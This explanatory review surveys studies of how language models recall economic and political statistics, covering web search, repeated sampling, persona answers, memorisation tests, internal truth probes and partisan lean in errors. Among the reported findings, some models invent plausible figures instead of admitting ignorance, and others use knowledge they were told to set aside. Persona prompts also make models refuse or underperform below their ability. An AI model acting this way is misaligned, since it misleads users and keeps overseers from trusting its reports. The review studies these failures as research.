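Asking for the "latest" figure causes a related problem, because a model has to know which figures were out on a given date. Crane and colleagues asked Claude to imagine it was the end of a working day in 2014 or early 2015 and to name the most recent month available for each of 13 statistics. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one statistic named a month whose figure was not yet out. Claude named an outdated month even more often. It did best on unemployment, which almost always comes out on the first Friday of the month, but still placed the release of the December 2014 report a week early. Naming the month in the question avoids this kind of mistake.

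### What web search changes

Zhao and colleagues gave four models web search and had them estimate sixteen US economic indicators every hour until the official release. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The indicators covered periods from November 2025 to March 2026.

For three of the indicators, the researchers kept GPT-5 running for five days after the release. Its answers moved to the official value within a day and stayed close to it. Its estimate of March 2026 unemployment went from 4.40–4.45% to the published 4.3%, and its estimate of first-quarter GDP growth went from 2.1–2.3% to 2.0%. Its inflation estimate rose from around 2.6% to 3.3%, though the last answer before the release had already reached 3.3%.

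Before a statistic is published, models have no official figure to find, and their estimates could be far off. The table gives each model's final estimate for March 2026 inflation and for three other releases that Zhao and colleagues chose as the clearest examples of a shared failure. Inflation is the change over a year, and the other rows are changes over a month, all in percent.

| Indicator | Official figure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-80B |
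|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, March | 3.3 | 3.30 | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Retail sales, March | 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Industrial production, March | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Durable goods orders, February | −1.4 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

On retail sales, industrial production and durable goods, all four models' estimates were off in the same direction. Each series had reversed sharply, and the estimates stayed too close to the recent trend. Professional forecasters did much better on retail sales and durable goods, but they too expected industrial production to rise.

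A model with a search tool can still give outdated figures. Qwen3-235B put unemployment at 3.9% in both of the months for which Zhao and colleagues report its answers, when the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%, a normalised error of about −10% on one of the best-known US statistics. Recent official figures would have shown that 3.9% was out of date. The researchers did not record what each model searched for, so Qwen may not have looked for those figures or may have disregarded them. In the earlier San Francisco test, adding the top ten Bing results to the prompt made GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts move more, but did not necessarily make them more accurate.

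GPT-5 appeared to use good sources. In a later set of 7,078 explanations, 62% of its citations were to official statistical sources. But only 12% of the explanations included the vintage of the data the model had used, so readers may not know whether even a well-sourced figure is a first release or a revision. These explanations are the model's own account of its work and may not match what determined the answer.

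The evidence that search finds published figures is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and three of the most closely watched numbers in the United States. A figure in the middle of a budget table, or one that several organisations estimate differently, is harder to look up.

### Asking the same question many times

Averaging several answers can make an estimate more accurate without any new information. Each answer can be split into the correct figure, an error common to all the model's answers, and a random error that differs each time:

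answer = correct figure + shared error + random error.

Random errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in an average. If they are independent, averaging *n* answers divides their typical size by the square root of *n*. Averaging does not reduce the error that all the answers share.

If a model's answers about a 4.7% unemployment rate average 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a single answer has a typical error of 0.5 points. The average of ten answers has a typical error of about 0.33, and the average of a hundred about 0.30. Further repetition only makes the user more certain of 5.0%. If the extra 0.3 points came from partisan text in the training data, averaging would help a researcher measure that slant but would not remove it.

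In Crane's test, the ten GDP estimates for a quarter typically had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Averaging them should leave roughly 0.25 points of random error, but the total error in the 2010s was 1.07 points, so most of the error left after averaging was common to all ten answers. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero hardly changed the spread of the estimates.

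In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampling a model repeatedly improves its estimates. They asked ten older models to estimate quantities such as how many marbles fill a cup, a company's sales the following year and state vote shares in the 2024 presidential election. They sampled 30 answers per question and compared the median with the average, the most common answer, and a single answer at temperature zero.

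Taking the median of a model's repeated answers was usually the best method or tied for best, and some models did give wildly wrong answers. Asked for Tesla's revenue in early 2024, which was $21.3 billion, one small model answered zero in nine of its 30 attempts and $65.4 billion in another. Zero was common enough that a majority vote could have picked it, while an answer near the median was about $25.7 billion. The median helped less with a stronger model. On questions about future sales, population and similar figures, GPT-4's median had an average error of 8%, the same as its single answer at temperature zero.

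The election forecasts still favoured the Democrats after this treatment. The prompt gave each state's presidential results since 1976 and asked what share of the vote Kamala Harris would receive. In the example the researchers mapped, from the small model Llama 2 7B, the median forecasts implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The other methods gave him even fewer, between 148 and 191, so the median reduced the error only a little. Chuang and colleagues leave the cause of the error open. It doesn't prove that the model's knowledge has a partisan slant, because voters can change their minds and small errors in vote share can flip whole states.

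Combining estimates from several models can remove errors specific to one of them. The median of the four inflation estimates in the table is 3.25%, very close to the official 3.3%, even though Qwen3-80B was 0.6 points too low. But combining estimates cannot remove an error that the models share. Their retail sales estimates were all between 0.40% and 0.60% and averaged 0.55%, less than a third of the official 1.7%, so no way of combining them would have come near the official figure.

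### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Crane's prompt told the model to estimate when unsure, and Zhao's required a number for every indicator. Both tests therefore measure how good a model's best guesses are, but not how often it would say it didn't know if the prompt allowed it. That rate matters to a user who cannot tell a remembered figure from an invented one.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) about 1,300 events from 2023 and 2024 that people had bet on at Polymarket, a prediction market. The prompt told the models not to make up details and to say so if they did not truly remember an event. A correct outcome with correct supporting details scored 1, a correct outcome with clear factual errors scored 0.5, and a wrong outcome scored 0.

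Recall was strongest for elections and economics, but average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 depending on the model and subject. Models could recall an event but get its details wrong. For example, one model correctly said that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but gave the wrong date for the ceremony.

The researchers then compared each model's recall of past events with its forecasts of similar ones. Forecasts were worse when the model failed to recall the earlier events, and the decline was about three times as large when it confidently recalled them incorrectly. The study is observational, so the false recall may not have caused the bad forecasts. Still, the result is a reason to prefer "I don't know" to a plausible figure, especially when someone will use that figure in another calculation.

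This test cannot replace a repeat of Crane's with current models, because most of it concerned outcomes, such as who won. The grader also accepted supporting numbers within about 10%, so a model could give 4.7% unemployment as 5.0% without penalty.

### Immigration, taxes, defence and local figures

Comparable tests on US immigration, taxes and defence are hard to find and may not exist. The closest in subject matter is *NaijaFacts* (2026), which asks models in five languages for facts about Nigeria, most of them numbers from official statistics. It matches these with questions about other countries, but its purpose is to separate a model's knowledge from the effect of the question's language.

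There is also little direct evidence on state, county and city figures. These appear less often in training text than national figures, so models should recall them less well. Chuang and colleagues found that their models forecast the 2025 German election less well than the American one. This fits the idea that models are less accurate on topics with less coverage, although forecasting an election is not the same as recalling a statistic.

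Becker's questions on immigration, taxes and defence cover national figures that journalists and campaigners often quote, which should help recall, but each figure has several versions. A model might blend defence's shares of total and discretionary spending, as Claude blended different releases of GDP data, and answer 30%. That is wrong by either definition, and by Becker's answer key it would look like the overestimate that Democrats tend to make. The immigration and tax figures also vary by source or release. Unemployment has one dominant official series and small revisions, so a model's close recall of it is a poor reason to trust the model on these subjects.

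## Does a persona's answer reveal what the model knows?

In the partisan experiment by Chuang and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers missed the correct figures by roughly 50% to 70% on average. Every agent played a Democrat or a Republican, so these errors don't show whether ChatGPT knew the figures. A model can recall the official unemployment rate and still give a different number in character.

The table separates four things that a study of personas can easily confuse. The answers are invented and concern the rate for December 2016.

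| | How a researcher can get at it | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored figure | Ask in many ways, or examine the model's internal states | 4.7% |
| Default answer | Ask with no persona | 4.7% or 4.9% |
| Guess about partisans | Ask what the average Republican would answer | 8% |
| Persona answer | Tell the model to be a Republican, then ask | 8% |

Here, a model stores a figure if its parameters make that figure a likely answer to at least some prompts. After "The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the rate for December 2016 was", a model might give "4.7" a probability of 85%. After "As a Republican, I'd say unemployment under Obama was around", the same model might give "4.7" a probability of 5% and "8" a probability of 30%. The parameters are the same in both cases, so the model still stores the official figure when it answers 8%.

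The default answer can also differ from the stored figure. A model might give 4.9% because that was the average for 2016 and appears in many of the same articles. A persona's answer also doesn't always match what the model predicts for real partisans. A model might predict that Republicans would answer 8% in an ordinary survey, but answer 6% when playing a Republican who expects to be paid for accuracy, as Chuang's agents do.

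### Real ignorance and acted ignorance

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether language models can forecast. To see how well a model would have predicted 2015 growth, they may tell it to ignore everything after 2010. But the model saw the 2015 figure in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that researchers then cannot judge its forecasting ability from its answer.

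Their argument compares the real model with an imaginary one. Let θ be the real model's parameters, and let θ₂₀₁₀ be the parameters it would have if its training text had stopped in 2010. Each model gives whichever answer *y* scores highest for the question *Q*. The researcher can add an instruction *P*, such as "use only data before 2011", but can observe only the real model:

observed answer = the *y* with the highest score *S*(*y*; *Q*, *P*, θ)

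wanted answer = the *y* with the highest score *S*(*y*; *Q*, θ₂₀₁₀).

The instruction changes *P* but not θ. A correct forecast may come from reasoning well from old data or from recalling the outcome. A wrong one may be a real mistake, or the model may be using its knowledge of past forecasts to imitate a forecaster of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, whatever the researcher observes is consistent with every possible value of the answer the researcher is trying to learn. Statisticians call a quantity "not identified" when the data cannot determine it in this way.

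For the same reason, a model that gives wrong figures in a memory test may still have learned the right ones, since another prompt might have produced them. But if it gives many exact figures that it could hardly have guessed, it must have learned them.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues first showed that GPT-4o had memorised many US economic statistics. They asked it for the US unemployment rate in each of the 405 months from January 1990 to September 2023, and its average error was 0.03 percentage points. For the 17 months after its knowledge cutoff, the average error was 0.26 points. Its estimates of monthly job growth had almost no error over the last nine years before the cutoff, but were off by 97% on average afterwards.

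They then tested whether an instruction could hide such knowledge. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it to estimate GDP growth for each quarter from 1990 to 2023, scoring whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 2.5%. They placed the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), in the user's message, or in both.

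| Where the 2010 limit appeared | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | No usable answer, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction to use no knowledge from after 2010 was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate after 2010 as before. Its 98% accuracy over 50 quarters is far too high for a forecaster who knows nothing after 2010, so the instruction clearly failed. In the earlier test without an artificial limit, GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time past its real cutoff, but that comparison is weak because it covers at most six quarters.

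When the user's message repeated the limit, GPT-4o mostly declined to answer and did worse on the quarters it attempted. It still had its later knowledge, as the system-prompt results show, although its refusals and worse answers alone might suggest otherwise. The system-prompt results don't show whether it used any of that knowledge in the answers it gave. An instruction in the user's message didn't always have this effect. When the researchers asked for the S&P 500 share index on a given day and forbade any knowledge from after the previous day, the average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%, compared with about 17% for dates after its real cutoff.

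Newer models have the same difficulty. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions. 201 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the other 276 resolved after every model's cutoff. The models forecast the older questions much better, as one would expect if they remembered the outcomes. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

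The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that resolved after both models' training data ended.

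The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the models' training data contains so much text about major political events. The models' written reasoning did not reliably show whether the instruction had worked. Forbidden information appeared in barely 1% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

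*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps explain why instructions only partly work. Three models were told to pretend their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When asked directly about something that had since changed, such as who was president, they gave the older answer 82.5% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but a model whose training data covers the pandemic tends to say 2021.

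Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at about 50% and 71%. This need not conflict with Li's results, because a reasoning model can work out that nobody in 2018 expected a pandemic and choose 2020 for that reason. To do so, it must know about the pandemic and be able to act as if it had not happened.

### How far the argument applies to partisan personas

The same argument applies when the prompt is "You are a typical Republican" instead of "ignore everything after 2010." If the model then gives an unemployment rate of 8%, it may not have learned the official rate, or it may have learned the rate but predicted that a Republican would guess higher. If it gives 4.7%, the official rate, it has evidently learned the figure, but it may have predicted that typical Republicans know the rate, or it may have failed to stay in character.

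The analogy is weak in one important respect, because a researcher can remove a persona but not what GPT-4o learned after 2010. The model with parameters θ₂₀₁₀ does not exist, but asking about unemployment without a persona takes only one more prompt. If the default answer is consistently 4.7%, the persona's 8% can't be due to ignorance, since both answers come from the same parameters.

A forecasting test works only if the model doesn't know the outcome, whereas a simulated survey requires only answers like those of real people. Researchers can check those answers against human data, as Chuang and colleagues did, and for that purpose a model that convincingly acts ignorant is as good as one that is ignorant. A persona's answer also doesn't have to be wrong, because some Republicans do know the unemployment rate. It is realistic for one persona to answer 4.7%, but it would not be realistic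 for all 35 to do so.

The argument is therefore strongest against studies that report only persona answers, because those answers can show how a model portrays partisans but not how much it knows.

### Personas that know too much or too little

Early work on simulated people found errors in both directions. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used simulated participants to repeat a study in which 52 people had answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. The model was given little more than a name for each participant, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner. Real people's answers vary widely, but with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, most simulated participants answered all ten questions exactly right. The paper calls this hyper-accuracy distortion and found that it grew as models became larger and developers trained them more to be helpful.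 The smaller, older models it tested gave more varied answers.

ChatGPT's median answer in the general-knowledge test was also exactly right, and at least half of its simulated participants gave that answer. By contrast, its errors in Chuang's experiment were large. The party labels there may have pulled its answers away from figures it could otherwise have given correctly, or it may have been unable to give them, since military spending as a share of the budget is harder to recall than the number of bones in the body. Without default answers, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

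Personas can also make a model perform below its ability. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5 and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The personas included a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, and supporters of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Most scored lower than a persona described only as "a human", which did about as well as the model with no persona. The physically disabled person and the religious person had the largest drops, of over 35% on average.

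For the disabled persona, 58% of the errors were refusals in which the model cited limits it assumed the persona had, even on questions it answered correctly as an able-bodied person. The remaining errors looked like ordinary mistakes, so a reader could not have told that the persona caused them. In one of their three instructions, the researchers asked for answers that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The scores therefore measure the model's assumptions about different people's competence and understate the model's own competence.

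This could also explain a partisan gap in accuracy. The Trump supporter's score fell sharply in some subjects and hardly at all in others, while the Obama supporter's was fairly steady. When a persona is wrong about unemployment, the error may reflect an assumption that its party's supporters are badly informed, not a view of which way they lean. GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected of the four models, still showed a drop for 42% of the personas. All four models are now old, so these figures don't describe current ones.

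### What a probe can read

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for information that its answers don't contain. As a model processes text, each layer represents the text up to that point as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to estimate something about the text.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, used probes to estimate statistics for 3,142 US counties, along with European regions and American companies. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the 4,096 hidden states at the last word in the 25th of its 32 layers. They then fitted the formula

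estimate = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆,

where the *h* values are the hidden states and *b* and the *w* values are numbers chosen to bring the estimates close to the official statistics. With more weights than counties, a formula could match every county it was fitted to and be useless for any other. The researchers prevented this by penalising large weights, and they tested the probe only on counties in states that they had left out of the fitting.

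The probe was judged mainly by how well it ranked counties from lowest to highest. It usually beat the model's written answers, with the largest advantage on obscure statistics such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. On common statistics, including population and the unemployment rate, the written answers were as good or better. The model wrote the exact population of many large counties, but for less familiar statistics it kept repeating the same few values, while the probe's estimates varied more smoothly.

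The paper's results show that the hidden states contain information from which a researcher can calculate a better estimate. This is a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say". The hidden states may record that a county is poor, rural and southern, and the probe can learn from official data that such counties have more overdue mortgages. The model may never have seen the mortgage figure or combined those clues itself. One of the paper's tests supports this reading. When the prompt named only a county and no statistic, a probe could still make useful estimates, though they were usually worse.

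A probe therefore shows what information is available inside a model, but not that the model uses it or treats the result as true. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes something closer to a hidden answer, where a model could know an answer perfectly, by the paper's measure of internal knowledge, and still be very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. For prominent statistics such as unemployment, Buckmann's results suggest that asking the model is usually enough.

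### Do internal signals of truth follow the persona?

A truth probe works the same way but estimates whether a statement is true. Researchers fit it to hidden states recorded while the model reads many true and false sentences. If the probe still marks a false statement as false when the model asserts it in character, the persona has probably changed what the model says more than how it represents the facts.

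*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, on claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. Giving Llama 3.3 70B a persona in the prompt reliably changed its answers but barely changed its internal signal of whether the claims were true. Further training on 300 examples of the character's speech had a similar effect. It raised the false claims' score by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

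The personas' behaviour was consistent with this. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and said that many experts disagreed, the lightly trained personas defended their false beliefs 14% of the time. They defended true statements from the same era 65% of the time, so they weren't giving in to every challenge. A more thorough character-training method raised the score of false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. A persona created by extensive training may therefore affect the model more deeply than one created by a prompt.

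Truth probes can be misleading, however. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on personas that deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a conspiracy theorist. Each probe rated a true and a false answer under the same persona prompt, and its score was how often it rated the true one higher, with 0.5 being chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90.

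Many of these probes were detecting something other than truth, such as whether an answer followed instructions. True answers usually do follow instructions, but when the prompt asks the model to play a flat-earther, the answer that follows instructions is false. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe to examples that included prompts asking for wrong answers. It scored 0.976, so it could still detect the model's usual view of the facts while the model played someone who denied them.

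Longer conversations can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B with a probe fitted to work even when the model is told to give wrong answers. When the model praised the spiritual power of chakras during a conversation, the probe's signal reversed for questions about chakras but hardly changed for general science facts. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the signal switched back and forth as the model changed roles. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in knowledge, which is consistent with how easily the signal switched back.

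These studies used different probes, models and topics, so their results can't be compared exactly. They suggest that a one-line persona usually leaves the model's representation of well-known facts intact, but that a long exchange in character can change the probe signal on the topic under discussion. The earlier answers of Chuang's agents stayed in the conversation, so their first estimates may be easier to interpret than their third.

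None of the three experiments tested partisan estimates of statistics. A false claim that "unemployment was 8%" is plausible because the figure was true of other months, and plausible falsehoods are harder for probes to detect than obvious ones like "the earth is flat." In Sturgeon's experiment, the historical beliefs scored 0.43 after the light training, which added only 0.05, so they must have started at nearly 0.4.

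### Asking the same question in four ways

Researchers can separate most of these possibilities without looking inside the model. For the December 2016 unemployment rate, they would ask in four separate conversations:

1. With no persona: "What was the US unemployment rate in December 2016?"
2. As a prediction: "What would the average Republican answer if a survey asked for the US unemployment rate in December 2016?"
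3. In persona: "You are a typical Republican. What was the US unemployment rate in December 2016?"
4. With an instruction to be official: "Give the seasonally adjusted rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for December 2016."

The table gives invented sets of answers and the most likely explanation for each.

| Default | Prediction | Persona | Official | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
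| 4.7% | 8% | 8% | 4.7% | The model recalls the rate and answers as it expects a Republican to |
| 4.7% | 8% | 4.7% | 4.7% | The model expects Republicans to guess high, but its persona does not |
| 4.7% | 5% | 8% | 4.7% | The persona is more extreme than the model's own prediction |
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 4.7% | The model can recall the rate, but its default answer departs from it |
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | The model lacks the rate, or these prompts fail to produce it |

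The researchers would repeat each prompt many times and do the same for Democrats. They could compare the predictions and persona answers with real partisans' answers to see whether the model predicts those answers poorly, or predicts them well but fails to reproduce them in character. Adding the fourth instruction to the persona prompt would show whether the model can still give the official figure while in character.

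Asking about several months would also help show where the persona's number comes from. A persona that answers 11% for January 2009, when the official rate was 7.8%, and 8% for December 2016 seems to be adding about three points to rates the model can recall. A persona that answers 8% both times may just be repeating a stock figure for unemployment under Obama. For comparison, asking about months after the knowledge cutoff would show how the persona answers when the model doesn't know the rate.

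The last row of the table would remain ambiguous even after thousands of repetitions, because the model might still answer 4.7% to a differently worded question. Lopez-Lira's point about one-sided tests applies here too. Researchers who get 8% from all four prompts can report that the model failed to recall the rate when asked in these ways, but not that it never learned it.

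## When a model gets a political fact wrong, does the error lean to one side?

A language model makes directional errors when its mistakes about political facts favour one party's story more often than the other's. For example, overestimating unemployment at the end of Obama's presidency favours the Republican story, and underestimating it favours the Democratic one. A model can also get facts wrong without favouring either party, if its mistakes help each about equally often.

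Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the errors in models' default answers about US political statistics lean to one side. Studies of related questions mostly find a lean to the left, but they measure opinions, unsupported sentences about the news, or predictions about economic policy rather than errors in statistics.

### The lean in opinions

Researchers know far more about models' opinions than about the direction of their factual errors. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions for the *Washington Post* and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest. The other four models ranged from 40%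 to 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two arguments. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way, and OpenAI could not reproduce the results. A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 found that one-sided left-leaning answers became less than half as common without the word limit and the other writing instructions. Some questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, also set a mainstream position against one that few Republicans hold.

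Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, avoided the short format by building prompts from real users' requests for essays, articles and other texts. They tested eight models that were current in late 2024. On 20 issues, they compared the models' texts with the views of Democratic and Republican voters who had answered questions on a political website. All the models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), the models were about 0.3 from the average Democratic position and 0.8 from the Republican one. The researchers caution that the 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole, and that the lean may come from training for broader aims such as fairness or truthfulness.

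Neither test measures factual accuracy. A model's answers can favor higher taxes on the wealthy and still correctly put federal revenue at 14.6% of GDP in 2010. The same training text and human ratings could slant a model's answers to both opinion and factual questions, but researchers have to test the factual answers separately.

### Unsupported statements about the news

*Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing factual accuracy. It studies hallucinations, which are statements that a model's source or the facts do not support, using 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022. Experts had labelled 10,261 of the articles left-leaning, 7,214 right-leaning and 4,252 centrist.

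For each article, Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about the main point. Four models, including Llama, then answered the question using only the article. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A program called ANAH-v2 compared every sentence of the answers with the article and marked it as supported, unverifiable or contradicted. The researchers counted unverifiable and contradicted sentences as hallucinations. They then used a second program, trained on the articles, to classify each hallucinated sentence as left-leaning or right-leaning.

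The table gives the results in percent. The last two columns leave out hallucinations about centrist articles.

| Model | Sentences hallucinated, all articles | Left-leaning articles | Centrist articles | Right-leaning articles | Hallucinations classified as left-leaning | Same, from right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
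| Mistral 7B | 14.2 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 66.9 | 61.9 |

Hallucination rates varied much more by model than by the article's political leaning. The three open models hallucinated slightly more about left-leaning articles, and GPT-4o-mini showed no difference. Hallucinations were most common on contested subjects such as presidential elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control.

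The classifier labelled 67.5% of the hallucinated sentences as left-leaning, including 63.2% of those about right-leaning articles. Wang and colleagues conclude that when these models hallucinate, they add left-leaning content regardless of the article's slant.

### Can the classifier support that conclusion?

The classifier was right about 74% of the articles held back for testing. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was also 0.74. It recognised 77% of the left-leaning articles and 70% of the right-leaning ones, so it answered "left" 53.4% of the time on a test set split evenly between the two. Wang and colleagues argue that this tilt is too mild to explain figures of 64% to 70%.

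If the classifier made the same mistakes on sentences as on articles, they would be right, and the true lean would be even larger than the reported one. Let *s* be the true share of left-leaning sentences. The classifier would correctly label 77% of those as left-leaning and wrongly give the same label to 30% of the others, so

share labelled left = 0.77*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*).

A labelled share of 67.5% then implies that *s* is about 80%.

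But the classifier was trained on headlines and the opening paragraphs of news articles, and the researchers used it on single sentences written by chatbots. Many of these sentences have no political content. A model might add that a hearing will take place on Thursday, and the classifier would have to label this left or right because it has no neutral option. If it labeled two thirds of neutral sentences left-leaning, it could produce the main result even if the models had no slant.

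The published figures give some reason to worry about this. The classifier labeled 77% of whole left-leaning articles and 30% of whole right-leaning articles "left", a difference of 47 points. For hallucinated sentences, the paper's percentages imply about 70% for those from left-leaning articles and 63% for those from right-leaning ones. This difference of only seven points could mean that the models ignored the article and added left-leaning content of their own, or that single sentences gave the classifier too little information and it tended to answer "left" when uncertain.

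The paper does not report how often the classifier called the supported sentences in the same answers left-leaning. That comparison would help to settle this, since the same models wrote those sentences in much the same style. If the classifier had called 45% of the supported sentences about right-leaning articles left-leaning, the 63.2% for hallucinated sentences would be good evidence of drift. If the figure were 62%, there would be almost no drift to explain. The paper instead tests its results against a baseline of 50%, and the very small *p*-values show only that the classifier did not answer "left" and "right" equally often.

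Some of the sentences flagged as hallucinations may also not be hallucinations. The paper reports that ANAH-v2, the program that flags them, is about 90% accurate, and nobody had validated it specifically on US political news. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of supported sentences, more than half of GPT-4o-mini's apparent hallucinations would be false alarms. An unverifiable sentence can also be true. If a model reads about an immigration bill and correctly adds that an earlier bill failed, it has broken its instructions but made no factual error. Even a real lean in these sentences could therefore reflect which true background facts the models add.

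### Does the lean grow when a model is unsure?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models hallucinate, and drift left, when they are guessing. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token *v*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. Averaged over a sentence, it was 0.64 for hallucinated sentences and 0.32 for supported ones. An increase of one unit multiplied the odds of a hallucination by about 40, but the two averages differ by only 0.32, which corresponds to roughly a tripling of the odds.

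Among the hallucinated sentences, the link between uncertainty and political slant varied by model. Each additional unit of entropy, the measure of uncertainty, multiplied the odds of a left-leaning label by 2.32 for DeepSeek and 1.47 for Llama. For Mistral the estimate was 0.71, which is in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. The researchers could not run a comparable analysis for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI reveals the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens.

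On the paper's interpretation, DeepSeek and Llama fall back on left-leaning associations when their uncertainty is high, whereas Mistral shows them regardless of its uncertainty. The pattern could also arise because uncertainty varies by topic. For example, it would appear if DeepSeek's uncertainty were higher on healthcare than on foreign affairs and the classifier tended to label sentences about healthcare as left-leaning. The analysis adjusted for sentence length but not for topic.

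### Mistakes about economic policy

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a firmer answer key, 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. The researchers gave 20 models a paragraph of context and asked whether one thing had increased another, decreased it, had no significant effect on it or had a mixed effect.

The researchers identified politically contested findings by asking four language models which result a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. For example, an interventionist might expect employment to hold up under a minimum wage, while a free-market supporter might expect it to fall. The expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these and the free-market expectation in 371. Two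 economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted well over 90% of them.

The models were right about 70.3% of the findings that suited interventionists and 59.8% of those that suited the market side. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction. The gap was widest on healthcare, at 20.2 percentage points, and almost absent on trade, at 1.0.

However, a model can be less accurate on one side's findings without its errors leaning to either side. A model that ignored every question and gave the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, which is how often that answer is correct, would be right about 57.7% of the interventionist findings and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of over 15 points. Its mistakes would still split evenly between the two sides, because there are fewer market findings but it would get a larger share of them wrong. The real models came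 close to this pattern, with 59.5% of their ideologically classifiable predictions on the interventionist side. Much of the accuracy gap could therefore come from the models having learned which kind of result economists publish more often.

Lee and colleagues also measured the direction of the errors themselves:

directional bias = 100 × (interventionist errors − market errors) / all errors.

The commercial models' mistakes leaned slightly toward the interventionist side, whose share of the errors was on average 2.3 percentage points larger than the market side's. For the open models, the average difference was 7.3 points. Of the 20 models, 15 made more mistakes on the interventionist side. Some newer models showed no accuracy gap in favour of intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate on market findings, and Gemini 3 Flash was about equally accurate on both kinds.

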